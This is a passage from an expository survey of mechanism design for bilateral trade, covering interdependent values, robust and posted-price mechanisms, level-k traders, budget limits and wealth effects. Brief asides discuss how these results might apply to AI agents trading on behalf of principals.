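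Simple prices also do worse when values are interdependent. With γ at 1/2, the best fixed price is 3/4, which captures 44% of the gains, compared with 75% for private values. A buyer who accepts probably has good news, which also makes the good worth more to the seller, and the seller has to allow for this. Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, find that if values are linear in the signals, some fixed price always secures at least a constant fraction of the best possible *welfare*, the expected value of the good to whoever ends up with it. Without linearity, there may be no such guarantee for any unsubsidised mechanism, even with single crossing. In one such case, the buyer knows its own value and the seller's value depends only on what the buyer knows.

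Large markets reduce the problem, as they do with private values. *Double auction with interdependent values* describes an ex post incentive compatible auction that approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

### Information with more than one part

Suppose a car is worth x + y to its seller, where x is how much the seller needs a car and y is this car's quality. It is worth z + y to the buyer, where z is the buyer's need. The seller knows x and y, and the buyer knows z. Quality adds the same amount to both values, so they should trade exactly when z exceeds x.

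Suppose one seller has x = 0.7 and y = 0.1, and another has x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, so both value their car at 0.8. If z is 0.5, the car with quality 0.1 is worth 0.6 to the buyer and should stay with its owner, while the car with quality 0.6 is worth 1.1 and should be sold. But any combination of a payment and a chance of selling is worth the same to both sellers. Each is therefore willing to make any report the other would make, so no payments can reliably separate them.

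Jehiel and Moldovanu adapted an example of Maskin's to make this point, and proved that the problem is general. A mechanism can distinguish a participant's signals only by how they affect that participant's own payoff, but efficiency may depend on how they affect the others. The theorem holds even without requiring budget balance or voluntary participation, so an unlimited subsidy wouldn't make exact efficiency possible. If one party's information matters only slightly to the other, exact efficiency still fails, but the loss is small.

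The impossibility also arises when every part of a participant's information affects its own payoff. Suppose two towns must choose between sites A and B for a shared airport, and only the first town has news about the sites. A unit of good news about A is worth 1 to each town, while a unit of good news about B is worth 1 to the first town and nothing to the second. One more unit of each leaves the first town's preference between the sites unchanged, so no incentive-compatible mechanism can change the decision in response. But the total value of A rises by 2 and that of B by 1, which can change the efficient choice. Efficiency is possible only if the two kinds of news affect the participant's own payoff in the same ratio as they affect the total. This condition holds with private values and in some symmetric cases, but almost any small change to the effects breaks it.

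The proof relies on signals being independent and on at least one participant's signal having more than one dimension. Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence their most restrictive assumption, because the side bets described in the previous section might separate participants whose beliefs differ. If every signal is a single number, the condition on the ratios becomes an inequality like single crossing, which small changes needn't break.

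In the car example, the best available rule uses only the seller's total, x + y. If x, y and z are independent and uniform on [0, 1], half the total is the best estimate of x, so the parties should trade when z exceeds (x + y)/2. This keeps 7/8 of the first-best gains if an outsider covers any deficit. This shortcut works when each participant cares about only two outcomes, such as getting the good or not. With more outcomes, the best available rule is much harder to find.

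A designer who doesn't know what participants believe about each other may want honesty to be optimal for every combination of signals, a property called ex post incentive compatibility. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) show that when signals are multidimensional and values interdependent, the only rules without randomisation that have this property in almost all problems are constant: they choose the same outcome whatever the participants report. They explain that any other rule would work only if certain trade-offs between pieces of information were the same for all participants, which isn't true of typical values. Correlation can't help, because a bet that is fair only on average doesn't make honesty optimal in every case.

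Bikhchandani separately examined the special case of trade in private goods, where each participant cares only about what it receives. The rule for the car shows that more is possible in this case. If the seller receives 2z and the buyer pays (x + y)/2 + y whenever they trade, honesty is optimal for both, whatever the other's signal. But the seller gains nothing by dividing its total honestly between x and y.

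### Paying after the payoffs are known

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, noticed that the impossibility results assume that participants can't observe their payoffs before the final payments. His mechanism divides the process into two stages:

1. The participants report their signals, and the mechanism chooses the outcome that is efficient according to those reports.
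2. Each participant observes what the outcome is worth to it and reports that value. The mechanism then pays each participant the others' reported values, adjusted by a term that its second report can't change.

The two sellers who valued their cars at 0.8 now have different incentives. If they sell, one receives 0.6 and the other 1.1, because the buyer later reports those values. The first is better off keeping the car and the second is better off selling it, which is the efficient outcome.

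The mechanism also solves the earlier lemons problem. After using the car, the buyer reports that it is worth 50 or 30, and the seller receives that amount minus 5. The buyer pays the value implied by the seller's original claim, minus 5. If both are honest, the two amounts match and each party gains 5. A seller who calls a bad car good still receives only 25. Kunimoto and Zhang show that any fixed discount between 0 and 10 keeps both willing to take part, and that a suitable version always works when only the seller has private information.

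The weak point is the last report. It doesn't affect the buyer's payment, so the buyer has no reason to prefer honesty to lying. A seller of a bad car could pay the buyer 1 to report 50, and the seller would then receive 20 more. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* changes the payments so that honesty in the second stage is strictly better than lying, if the others are honest.

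Voluntary participation remains difficult when both parties have private information. In the linear example with γ at 1/2, Mezzetti's payments would need a subsidy of 1/3, which is more than the one-stage payments need. Kunimoto and Zhang therefore propose fining liars. If the parties trade, the buyer pays its full value, and a mismatch between that value and the one it later observes shows that the seller lied. If they don't trade, what the seller learns about the good can show that the buyer lied. In the linear example, a fine of 1 makes efficient trade voluntary and balanced if γ is the same for both parties, but the buyer gains nothing. In *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values*, Kunimoto and Zhang (2026) obtain approximately efficient voluntary trade under a more general condition on how the values depend on each other.

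### Participants whose information adds little

It takes less money to get a participant to report honestly when the others already know most of what that participant could reveal. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, call such a participant *informationally small*. They measure a participant's *informational size* by how likely a false report is to greatly change the probabilities that everyone's reports together imply.

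In their example, three bidders want an object whose value to each depends on which of two equally likely states is true. Each bidder has a private signal of the state that is right with probability ρ, and the errors are independent. The bidders report their signals to the mechanism, which announces the resulting probability of each state and then runs a second-price auction. The announcement turns the problem into one with private values, because the bidders no longer need each other's information. To keep the signal reports honest, the mechanism pays a reward to every bidder whose report agrees with the majority.

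If ρ is 0.9, a lie changes the announced probability by about 0.22 on average. If ρ is 0.99, the average change is 0.03, because the other two bidders nearly always agree. Let D be the largest difference the state makes to anyone's value. A bidder can then gain at most about 0.22D on average by lying in the first case and 0.03D in the second, and rewards of 0.35D and 0.03D are enough to deter it. The rewards rely on correlated signals, because a bidder has to expect the others to see what it sees. Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem therefore doesn't apply. But unlike the bets used to extract the surplus, these rewards become smaller as each participant's information matters less.

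A buyer and a seller on their own gain little from this, because if their signals conflict and are equally accurate, nothing shows which is right. Even when ρ is 0.99, one party's lie usually moves the probability from nearly 1 to 1/2. They would need other informed participants for each party's report to have only a small effect on the probability.

### AI agents with different evidence

None of these papers considers AI agents, but their conditions suggest what would happen when agents have different evidence about a shared fact. Suppose one agent's principal wants to deploy a technology that could harm both that principal and the other agent's principal. Deployment might benefit the first principal by 0.8 and harm each principal by 0.5, or benefit the first by 0.4 and harm each by 0.1. The first principal's net gain is 0.3 in both cases, but the two principals' combined gain is −0.2 in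 the first case and +0.2 in the second. If only the first agent knows the benefit and the harm, and the other agent's information is independent of them, the impossibility result applies in full.

Evidence about the same technology is usually correlated, though. If many agents have tested it separately, each is informationally small, and modest rewards for agreeing with each other could lead them to report honestly. This would fail if the agents shared a blind spot from their training, because the rewards would then favour repeating the common mistake, and an agent that had found the danger would lose money by reporting it.

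Bargaining over relative strength fails for a different reason. Suppose two agents' principals claim a resource worth 1, and a conflict would cost each of them 0.05. The first principal knows whether its chance of winning is 0.8 or 0.4, and the second considers these equally likely. A peaceful division is always efficient, so Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem is not an obstacle. But the first principal won't accept less than 0.75 when it is strong, and it can claim to be strong when it isn't, so a division that always avoids conflict must give it at least 0.75 in both cases. The second expects 0.35 from fighting, so together they would need at least 1.10, which is more than the resource is worth. Mezzetti's payments don't help, because the principals' payoffs reveal the first one's strength only if they fight.

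Realised payoffs are easiest to measure for routine services. If an agent buys computing time or a dataset, logs can show how much time or money the purchase saved, and a platform that read the logs wouldn't have to rely on the buyer's last report. If the report is still necessary, a principal loses nothing by instructing its agent to be honest when indifferent, although the other party would have to trust that instruction. Safety is much harder to measure, because a rare failure may take years to appear and a technology that nobody deploys produces no record of the harm it would have caused. Payments would have to wait for the evidence, with enough money held back to cover them.

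## Doing without a common prior

Most of the mechanisms described so far, including the expected-externality payments and the bets on correlated values, work only if the designer knows how likely each value is. The participants must also hold the beliefs that the designer assumes, because honesty is best for them only on average. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would come close to reality only by repeatedly weakening such assumptions (quoted in Daske 2018, *Externality Assessments, Welfare Judgments, and Mechanism Design*). Economists call this the *Wilson doctrine*. For trade, it means looking for rules that work whatever the parties believe about each other.

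### What a wrong prior does to honesty

In the uniform example, the expected-externality mechanism charges the buyer 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2. Suppose a buyer with value 0.8 has heard that the seller needs cash, and believes that s is uniform on [0, 1/2]. If this buyer reports honestly, it is certain it will get the good and expects to gain 0.27. If it reports 0.5, it is still certain it will get the good, but it pays 0.195 less. The 0.195 is the charge for taking the good from sellers with values between 0.5 and 0.8, and this buyer believes there are no such sellers.

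This lie prevents efficient trades if the buyer is wrong about the seller, and does no harm if the buyer is right. But other buyers' lies will do harm even when the belief is right. For example, a buyer with value 0.2 and the same belief does best to report 0.4, and then sometimes buys from a seller who values the good more than the buyer does.

In general, if a buyer with value b believes the seller's value has density f, any best report r strictly inside the range satisfies r = b·f(r). Honesty is therefore best for every buyer only if f equals 1 throughout, as the designer assumed. Small disagreements with that prior matter much less. If the buyer's density falls steadily from 1.2 at s = 0 to 0.8 at s = 1, a buyer with value 0.8 does best to report about 0.73, but gains only 0.0035 over reporting honestly.

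Gorelkina (2017), in *The expected externality mechanism in a level-k environment*, studies such misreports in group decisions. Suppose two people share an office, and each person's discomfort grows with the square of the difference between the actual temperature and the one they prefer. The efficient temperature is the average of their two preferred temperatures. If one person expects the other's report to be 2 degrees lower on average than the prior implies, that person reports 1 degree too high. Someone who anticipates this reports half a degree too low, and the error halves with each further step of reasoning. In larger groups the errors shrink more slowly. Gorelkina suggests that a designer who doesn't know what participants expect could have them bet on each other's reports.

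The designer can do without some parts of the prior. Daske considers two people who may also feel altruism or spite towards each other, where each knows only the strength of their own feelings. The expected-externality payments keep both honest however these feelings are distributed, provided the decision rule ignores the feelings. The designer still has to know how the values themselves are distributed.

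### Mechanisms that work for all beliefs

In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) made Wilson's demand precise. They let a participant's type include its beliefs about the others' values, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. They then asked when a goal that is achievable for every possible set of such types is also achievable by an ex post incentive compatible mechanism. With private values, that means one in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

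If honesty is best against every combination of the others' values, it is also best on average, whatever the participant believes. The converse also holds. A mechanism that works for all beliefs must keep a participant honest even if they are certain of the others' values, whatever those values are, so it must make honesty best against each combination.

The second argument has a gap, because a mechanism could ask participants for their beliefs and make payments depend on the answers. Bergemann and Morris show that this doesn't help if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of values, or if utility is quasilinear and payments are unrestricted. It can help in some problems where the budget must balance, because the designer then accepts many payments but can't choose them freely. This exception doesn't apply to a buyer and a seller, because the two requirements are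 equivalent when there are only two participants, as Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) note in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*.

Narrowing the range of beliefs a mechanism must handle doesn't necessarily make efficiency possible. For public projects with a common shock, Hellwig requires only that honesty remain in people's interest when the distributions of the shock and of their values change. With more than two people, no mechanism that treats everyone alike can meet this weaker standard, choose efficiently and balance the budget, even though participation is compulsory.

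### Posted prices

A *posted-price mechanism* fixes a price in advance, and the parties trade if both accept it. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) found that posted-price mechanisms are essentially the only balanced and voluntary mechanisms that give both the buyer and the seller a dominant strategy.

The reason is easiest to see without randomness. Suppose either party can walk away after seeing the terms, so no money moves unless they trade. If the buyer's report could change the price it pays, the buyer would choose the report that gave the lowest price. The price therefore can't depend on the buyer's report and, by the same argument, the price the seller receives can't depend on the seller's report. Since the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, the price must be the same in every trade.

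Hagerty and Rogerson proved their result under some technical conditions, which Čopič and Ponsatí removed. They showed that every robust trading mechanism, including those that use lotteries, gives the parties the same payoffs as a posted price drawn at random. This can be hard to recognise when the price seems to depend on both reports. Suppose the buyer reports b, the seller reports s and, if b is higher, they trade with probability b − s at the price halfway between. Honesty is a dominant strategy in this mechanism, and the expected payoffs are the same as with a posted price drawn uniformly from [0, 1], which falls between s and b with probability b − s and averages (b + s)/2 when it does.

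In the uniform example, the buyer accepts a posted price p with probability 1 − p and the seller accepts it with probability p. When both accept, the buyer's value averages (1 + p)/2 and the seller's averages p/2, so the average gain is 1/2. The expected gains are therefore

p(1 − p)/2

which is largest at p = 1/2. Trade then happens a quarter of the time and yields expected gains of 1/8, or 75% of the first best, compared with 84% for the second best.

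A badly chosen price reduces the gains from trade, but it gives neither party a reason to lie. In the uniform example, a price of 0.3 achieves 63% of the first-best gains, and a price of 0.1 achieves 27%. Letting one party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer also yields gains of 1/8, if that party knows the distribution of the other's value.

Some improvement is possible if the budget doesn't have to balance exactly. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a mechanism that sometimes runs a surplus and yields higher expected gains than any posted price.

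The result for one good extends only partly to several. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) proves that posted prices remain the only robust option among mechanisms that don't use randomness. But prices don't settle how much to trade. Suppose that at a fixed price per unit the buyer would like two units and the seller would rather sell one. Each can gain by claiming that the other's preferred quantity is unacceptable. According to *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2018), with up to M units for sale, no mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy can guarantee more than 1/M of the largest gains from a trade both would accept at the fixed price. Picking the quantity at random achieves that 1/M. If each extra unit is worth less to the buyer and costs the seller more to give up, the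 guarantee for ten units rises from 10% to 34%.

### Traders who prepare for the worst

The theorem assumes that each trader has one probability distribution for the other's value. A trader might instead consider several distributions possible and choose the report with the highest average payoff under the least favorable distribution for that report. This is a form of *ambiguity aversion*.

In the extreme case, a cautious trader judges each report by the gain it guarantees and rules out no value the other trader might have. Under the halfway price, a buyer with value 0.8 might report 0.53 in the hope of paying less, but the seller's value may be above 0.53, so the report guarantees no gain. Honesty guarantees no gain either, and no other report does better, so the buyer has no reason to lie. Luciano de Castro and Nicholas Yannelis proved that efficiency and honesty never conflict for such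 traders. But the incentive to be honest is fragile, because the buyer is indifferent between honesty and many lies.

In 2016 Alexander Wolitzky worked out exactly when traders who know little beyond each other's average value can trade efficiently. One of his solutions uses a reference price. In the uniform example, suppose this price is 1/2 and each trader knows only that the other's value lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2. They trade whenever b exceeds s, at a price of 1/2 if that lies between their reports, and otherwise at whichever report is closer to 1/2.

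A seller with value 0.6 receives exactly 0.6 from any buyer who reports more, so it would like to claim 0.7. But the buyer's value might always be 1/2, in which case claiming 0.7 gains nothing. An honest seller with value 0.2 can count on an average gain of about 0.11. If it claims 0.4 instead, it still sells at 1/2 to every buyer with a value above 1/2, but loses some sales to buyers with lower values. If it claims more than 1/2, it can no longer count on any gain. The same reasoning keeps buyers honest, so trade is efficient, voluntary and balanced.

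The reference price works only if it is at least the buyers' average value and at most the sellers'. No such price exists if buyers value the good more than sellers do on average, which is when trade matters most. Wolitzky's other solution, a double auction, covers more cases. The traders must also be this cautious, because a buyer who assigns the seller's value a uniform distribution would again understate its own.

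### Traders who reason only a few steps

Experiments suggest that people facing an unfamiliar game often don't play an equilibrium. In the *level-k* model, a level-1 player assumes the others choose at random and chooses the best response to that, a level-2 player assumes the others are level 1, and so on. Most people in these experiments act like players at one of the lowest two or three levels.

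*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford 2015) applies this model to the split-the-difference game. With uniform values, a level-1 buyer bids 2b/3, which is 1/12 less than in the linear equilibrium, and a level-1 seller asks 1/12 more. They trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/2, and their expected gains fall to half of the first best. Level-2 traders expect such offers and concede more in their own. Their expected gains are about 0.15, slightly more than the second best of 0.14. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the second best limits only traders with correct beliefs.

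The revelation principle fails here because changing a mechanism's form can change what traders expect. If a referee collects honest reports and applies the second-best rule, level-1 traders gain more than in the split-the-difference game and level-2 traders gain less. With uniform values, random and honest reports have the same distribution, so traders at every level report honestly under the referee's rule. Crawford finds that for nearly all other distributions, a designer who doesn't know the traders' levels and wants them all to report honestly has to use a posted price. He thus derives the need for dominant strategies from the designer's uncertainty about how traders think, rather than assuming it.

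*Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion by letting traders report more than their values. Suppose the seller's cost is 2 or 6 and the buyer's value is 3 or 7, all equally likely. Let the price be 3 when the value is 3 and the cost is 2, and 6 when the value is 7 and the cost is 6. When the value is 7 and the cost is 2, the buyer is honest only if the price is at most 4, and the seller only if it is at least 5, so no single price keeps both honest.

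But each level-k trader thinks it has reasoned further than the other. If the traders also report their levels, the mechanism can set a price of 4 when the buyer's level is higher and 5 when the seller's is higher. Each then expects the price that makes honesty worthwhile. Kneeland proves that mechanisms of this general kind always make efficient trade possible, even if the designer doesn't know the traders' beliefs about values or levels.

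The two results differ because Kneeland's mechanism may trade the same pair of values at different prices. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, shows that this distinction matters for many theories of behaviour. If the designer requires one outcome for each combination of values, Bayesian incentive compatibility remains necessary even when traders' expectations are wrong, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result still holds. Allowing several outcomes lets different traders expect different ones. Kneeland's traders can't both be right about who has reasoned further, so the mechanism could stop working as they gain experience. Crawford notes that players with enough practice in similar games tend to reach equilibrium.

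### Prices taken from past values

A designer who doesn't know the distribution of values can use past data to set a posted price. If the buyer's and seller's values follow the same unknown distribution, and the price is a single earlier draw from it, the expected gains are exactly half of the first-best gains, whatever the distribution. The seller's value, the buyer's value and the price are equally likely to fall in any order, and the parties trade only when the price lies above the seller's value and below the buyer's, which happens one time in six. They then gain the distance between the highest and lowest of three draws, which averages 1.5 times the distance between two draws. The expected gains are therefore a quarter of the average distance between two draws. Efficient trade would yield half of that average distance, because the buyer has the higher value half the time.

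*Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) adds a broker who must earn a profit. The broker knows one past buyer's value and one past seller's value, offers the buyer the higher of the two as a price and the seller the lower, and keeps the difference if both accept. When buyers' and sellers' values come from the same distribution, this secures at least 7/24 (about 29%) of the first-best gains. If buyers' values tend to be higher than sellers', the broker instead charges the buyer the past buyer's value and pays the seller the past seller's value. The guarantee is then about 12.5%, compared with 25% for a single price without a broker.

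The guarantee for the broker's profit is much weaker. With a common distribution that meets a condition on hazard rates, it is 2/55 (about 3.6%) of what a fully informed broker could earn. In the uniform example, the share is 40%. The table compares the rules in that example.

| Rule | Expected gains | Share of first best | Who must know the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best mechanism | 9/64 | 84% | Designer and traders |
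| Take-it-or-leave-it offer | 1/8 | 75% | Party making the offer |
| Best posted price | 1/8 | 75% | Whoever sets the price |
| One past value as the price | 1/12 | 50% | Nobody |
| Broker with two past values | 1/20 | 30% | Nobody |

More data would help whoever sets the price, but a single price for both sides can't achieve more than 75% of the possible gains here. More data can also hurt the traders if the broker uses it to maximise profit. Hajiaghayi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a profit-maximising broker who knows both distributions can't guarantee the traders any fixed share of the gains. Their own guarantees hold because the broker follows a fixed rule.

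The data must also come from other people's trades, because sellers who know that their report today will set their price tomorrow have a reason to overstate what the good is worth to them.

### Would AI agents share a prior?

None of these papers studies AI agents, but their conditions suggest what agents would need to share. Models trained on similar data may make similar forecasts of what a good is worth to a typical buyer. Agents could also agree on a forecasting model and a set of public data. Each could then run the forecast, check that the results match, and know that the other can do the same. A platform could use that forecast as the prior when it calculates payments.

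The agents needn't agree exactly. In the example with the slightly tilted density, the buyer could gain at most 0.0035 by lying, so a small cost of lying, or an instruction to be honest, could be enough to prevent it. Forecasts by models from different developers might differ by no more than that tilt for a standard product, but they could differ much more for an unusual one.

Private context is a bigger problem. If an agent's principal has told it that the seller needs cash, the agent is in the same position as the buyer who gained 0.195 by lying. It may accept the public forecast for sellers in general but believe something different about this one. Inspecting the model's weights wouldn't reveal that belief, because it comes from the agent's instructions.

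Asking agents for their beliefs creates a new incentive to lie. If the platform calculated the expected-externality payments from the buyer's own forecast, the buyer would claim that the sellers it displaces are rare. The platform could reward accurate forecasts, but the rewards would have to exceed what the agent saves by distorting its forecast.

Level-k mechanisms seem even less suited to agents that run on the same model. A copy that knows it is facing another copy has little reason to think it has reasoned further than the other. Agents that trade thousands of times can also learn which prices they actually get.

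A posted price avoids all these difficulties, because an agent only has to know whether its principal values the good at more than the price. A platform that handles many similar trades, such as sales of computing time, could set the price from other agents' past trades. The platform would have no such data for a one-off contract, and a badly chosen price could lose most of the gains from trade.

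## Money and quasilinear utility

Posted prices, like nearly all the mechanisms so far, rely on quasilinear utility, so the size of a payment doesn't affect who should have the good. If the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.5, they should trade whether the buyer pays 0.1 or 0.7, so a designer can choose payments purely to reward honesty. A gain in one case can also make up for an equal loss in another, which is why a buyer would sign an early contract that sometimes charges it 0.115 and gives it nothing in return. The parties must also have enough money to pay, as Cramton and colleagues explicitly assume. When these assumptions fail, efficient trade can become easier or harder.

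### When money is worth more to the owner

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) gives an example where efficient trade becomes easier. A party with money m has utility m without the good and (1 + θ)m with it, where θ is the party's type, between 0 and 1. Having the good therefore makes money more useful, as having a house might make furniture more worth buying.

Suppose each party has 1 unit of money and a type of 0.5. The buyer would pay at most 1/3 for the good, and the seller would accept no less than 1/2, so they can't agree on a sale. But they can toss a coin for the good and all the money. The winner's utility is 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the loser's is 0, so each has an expected utility of 1.5. Before the toss, the seller's utility was 1.5 and the buyer's was 1, so in expectation the buyer gains and the seller breaks even.

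Garratt and Pycia prove that this lottery is efficient whatever the parties' types are, because money is never worth less to the party that has the good. If the parties start with different amounts of money, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The parties don't report their types, so neither can gain by lying. The lottery needs no subsidy, and every type is willing to take part.

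"Efficient" has a weaker meaning here than in earlier sections. It means *Pareto-efficient*: no other arrangement would make one party better off without hurting the other. The draw may well give the good to the party with the lower type. The loser gets nothing, so something has to hold both parties to the result.

### How far the result extends

The general result applies to *normal* goods, which a party will pay more for as it becomes richer. Garratt and Pycia show that, for almost any initial division of money, efficient, voluntary and balanced trade is possible if the parties' private information doesn't affect their utility too much, or if the range of possible types is narrow enough. The result also requires a technical condition on how types affect the usefulness of money.

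Narrowing the range doesn't help when utility is quasilinear and both values lie in the same interval, because the rents remain twice the gains from trade. With a normal good, a lottery can benefit both parties even when they know each other's types. That benefit remains as the range narrows, while the rents shrink towards zero. (If the seller is rich enough, keeping the good is already efficient, and if the seller is poor enough, a sale at a fixed price is.)

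The mechanism reverses the usual roles of payments and outcomes. Efficiency determines how much money each party should hold if the seller keeps the good, and how much if the buyer gets it. The designer can still adjust the probability of each outcome to make honesty worthwhile.

In one example, utility is the logarithm of a party's money, plus its type if it has the good, and types are uniform between 2 and 100. Garratt and Pycia calculate that a seller of type 51 that claims to be type 2 ends up with more money on average, but its chance of keeping the good falls from 50.5% to 43.3%, and its expected utility falls from 24.9 to 22.0.

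The seller in this example starts with less than one part in 10²² of the money, which creates an extreme wealth effect, so the example doesn't show that ordinary traders could do the same. In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia (2023) report that efficient trade is possible with empirically grounded levels of risk aversion, even when the parties have substantial private information. But it is possible in fewer cases as utility gets closer to quasilinear, so the result helps little with deals that are small compared with the parties' wealth. The parties usually also need a common prior. When efficiency requires a lottery and both parties keep some money however it turns out, almost no utility functions allow a mechanism in which honesty is best for every combination of types.

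### Divisible goods

Efficient trade is sometimes also possible with quasilinear utility if the parties can choose how much to trade. McAfee worked out the exact conditions in 1991, and gives the labour supplied by a union as an example of a good whose quantity can vary.

Suppose a quantity q is worth (2 + b)q − q²/2 to the buyer and costs the seller sq, with b and s independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The efficient quantity is 2 + b − s, which is always between 1 and 3, so every pair should trade at least one unit. The mechanism can charge every buyer 1.5 for the first unit, its value when b = 0, and pay every seller 1, its cost when s = 1, which leaves a surplus of 0.5. Beyond the first unit, the efficient quantity depends on the parties' types, and giving them an incentive to report those types truthfully costs, on average, 0.25 more than the extra trade yields. The surplus covers this,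 so efficient trade needs no subsidy.

If the 2 in the buyer's value were 1, no unit would be certain to trade and the shortfall of 0.25 would remain. The mechanism avoids a shortfall only if the number in place of the 2 is at least about 1.71. Divisibility therefore helps when the parties are sure to trade a large amount and are uncertain only about the rest. Garratt and Pycia describe McAfee's result as relying on a budget breaker, but when types are independent, expected-externality payments can balance the budget exactly.

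### Aversion to risk

Many of the mechanisms in earlier sections make honesty best only on average, which may not be enough for a party that dislikes risk. For example, suppose a buyer under the expected-externality payments values the good at 0.8 and judges each report by its average payoff minus half the variance. The buyer does best to report about 0.87, because the higher report makes it more certain of getting the good. Groves payments and posted prices avoid this problem because they make honesty a dominant strategy.

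Risk aversion can also reduce the losses from dishonest offers. A buyer who bids low in the split-the-difference game risks losing the trade, so a more risk-averse buyer bids closer to its true value. Garratt and Pycia note that Chatterjee and Samuelson found the game approaches full efficiency as the traders become infinitely risk-averse.

### Spending limits

If the buyer in the uniform example can pay at most 0.3, the expected-externality contract is infeasible, because it can require a payment of 0.75. The best posted price then falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduces the share of the gains it captures from 75% to 63%.

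Some of this loss would remain even if both values were public. A buyer who values the good at 0.8 can't pay enough to buy it outright from a seller who values it at 0.5. But the buyer could pay 0.3 for a 60% chance of getting it. On average, the seller would break even and the buyer would gain 0.18. If the parties know both values, outright sales can capture at most 66% of the gains from trade, and lotteries raise that maximum to 89%.

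Maximizing the parties' total value is an unrealistic goal when their budgets are limited. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) explains that economists look for Pareto-efficient outcomes instead.

Even this is difficult if the limits are private. *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) proves that no deterministic auction always reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome while making honesty a dominant strategy, keeping participation voluntary and never paying bidders. An auction designed by Lawrence Ausubel meets all these requirements when budgets are public. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) shows that a randomized mechanism can work when budgets are private, because randomness can deter bidders from overstating their budgets. For example, an auction could replace a guaranteed payment of 2 with a 20% chance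 of paying the whole declared budget of 10. A bidder with only 5 wouldn't declare 10, because it might then owe more than it has.

Markets also tend to favour buyers with cash over buyers with high values. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2013) finds that assigning a good at random and allowing resale can produce more total value than a competitive market. The best scheme sells lottery entries at a discount and pays people with low values to stay out. *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification* (Li, 2021) adds the option of checking budgets at a cost. Participants who report low budgets receive more cash and pay less to enter the lottery, but they face random inspections and a higher tax if they resell.

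### Payments that nobody can enforce

Spending limits have a different effect if a party can promise more than it has and then default. Suppose the buyer in the expected-externality contract has deposited 0.25 and nobody can collect more. Buyers with values above 0.25 then do best to claim a value of 1, because this gets them the good for 0.25 whatever the seller reports. The deposit therefore has to be 0.75, even though the buyer pays only 0.25 on average.

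### Mechanisms without money

Without payments, honesty is much harder to achieve. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that when there are three or more possible outcomes and participants may rank them in any order, honesty is a dominant strategy under a deterministic rule only if one participant is a dictator, whose favourite outcome always wins. Groves payments avoid this result because everyone prefers more money to less and values it at a constant rate, which rules out most rankings.

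Assuming that everyone prefers more of every good is not enough to avoid dictatorship. Momi's *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods* reports that Zhou showed in 1991 that when two people exchange goods, every Pareto-efficient rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorial. Momi proves that with at least as many goods as people, such a rule always gives everything to one person, though not necessarily the same person each time. No owner would voluntarily accept such a rule, because it might take everything they have.

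Artificial money can help when nobody owns the goods yet. In a common scheme, everyone receives the same number of tokens and spends them at prices that match demand to supply. *Targeting Without Transfers* (Tokarski, 2026) gives conditions under which this produces the most welfare possible without real money. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) describes a scheme with random token budgets instead, which achieves approximate efficiency and strong incentives for honesty in large markets. But tokens have no value outside such a scheme, so they can't compensate a seller who wants nothing else it offers. Quotas on reports, described earlier, can replace money when the same parties make many decisions.

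Wasteful effort, such as waiting in line, can also reveal who wants something most. Suppose two people want an unowned good and their values are uniform on [0, 1]. Tossing a coin gives it to someone who values it at 1/2 on average. If they compete by waiting, the winner values it at 2/3 on average, but together they waste effort worth 1/3 on average, so the coin toss is better. Effort works better when a few people have much higher values than the rest. Suppose each person's value is 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 1. The coin toss then yields 1.9 on average. Giving priority to anyone who completes a pointless task that takes effort worth 0.5, just enough to deter people with the low value, yields 2.61 after subtracting the wasted effort. But a buyer's wasted effort doesn't benefit the owner of a good, so it can't persuade the owner to give it up.

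### What AI agents could use as money

AI agents that act for people can already pay with ordinary money. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets personal agents pay retailers and government services. Agent Pay uses x402, an open-source protocol revived by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The protocol lets the two sides agree to use a card, a stablecoin (a digital token tied to a currency) or another form of payment. The payments company Block joined the x402 Foundation in September 2026, according to *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026). Several standards coexist, and PYMNTS expects that none will win outright (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Roberts expects stablecoins to make payments of a few cents practical, which would suit mechanisms that need many small transfers.

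These articles don't discuss mechanism design, but the theory's conditions suggest what a principal would have to specify for an agent. In a demonstration Roberts describes, a business owner gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. A company's utility is probably close to linear over such a small sum, but the agent has a private spending limit. It also needs to know what unspent money is worth. If its only goal is to get the best campaign for at most $400, it will spend all its remaining money on the slightest improvement, and payments within that limit won't influence its reports.

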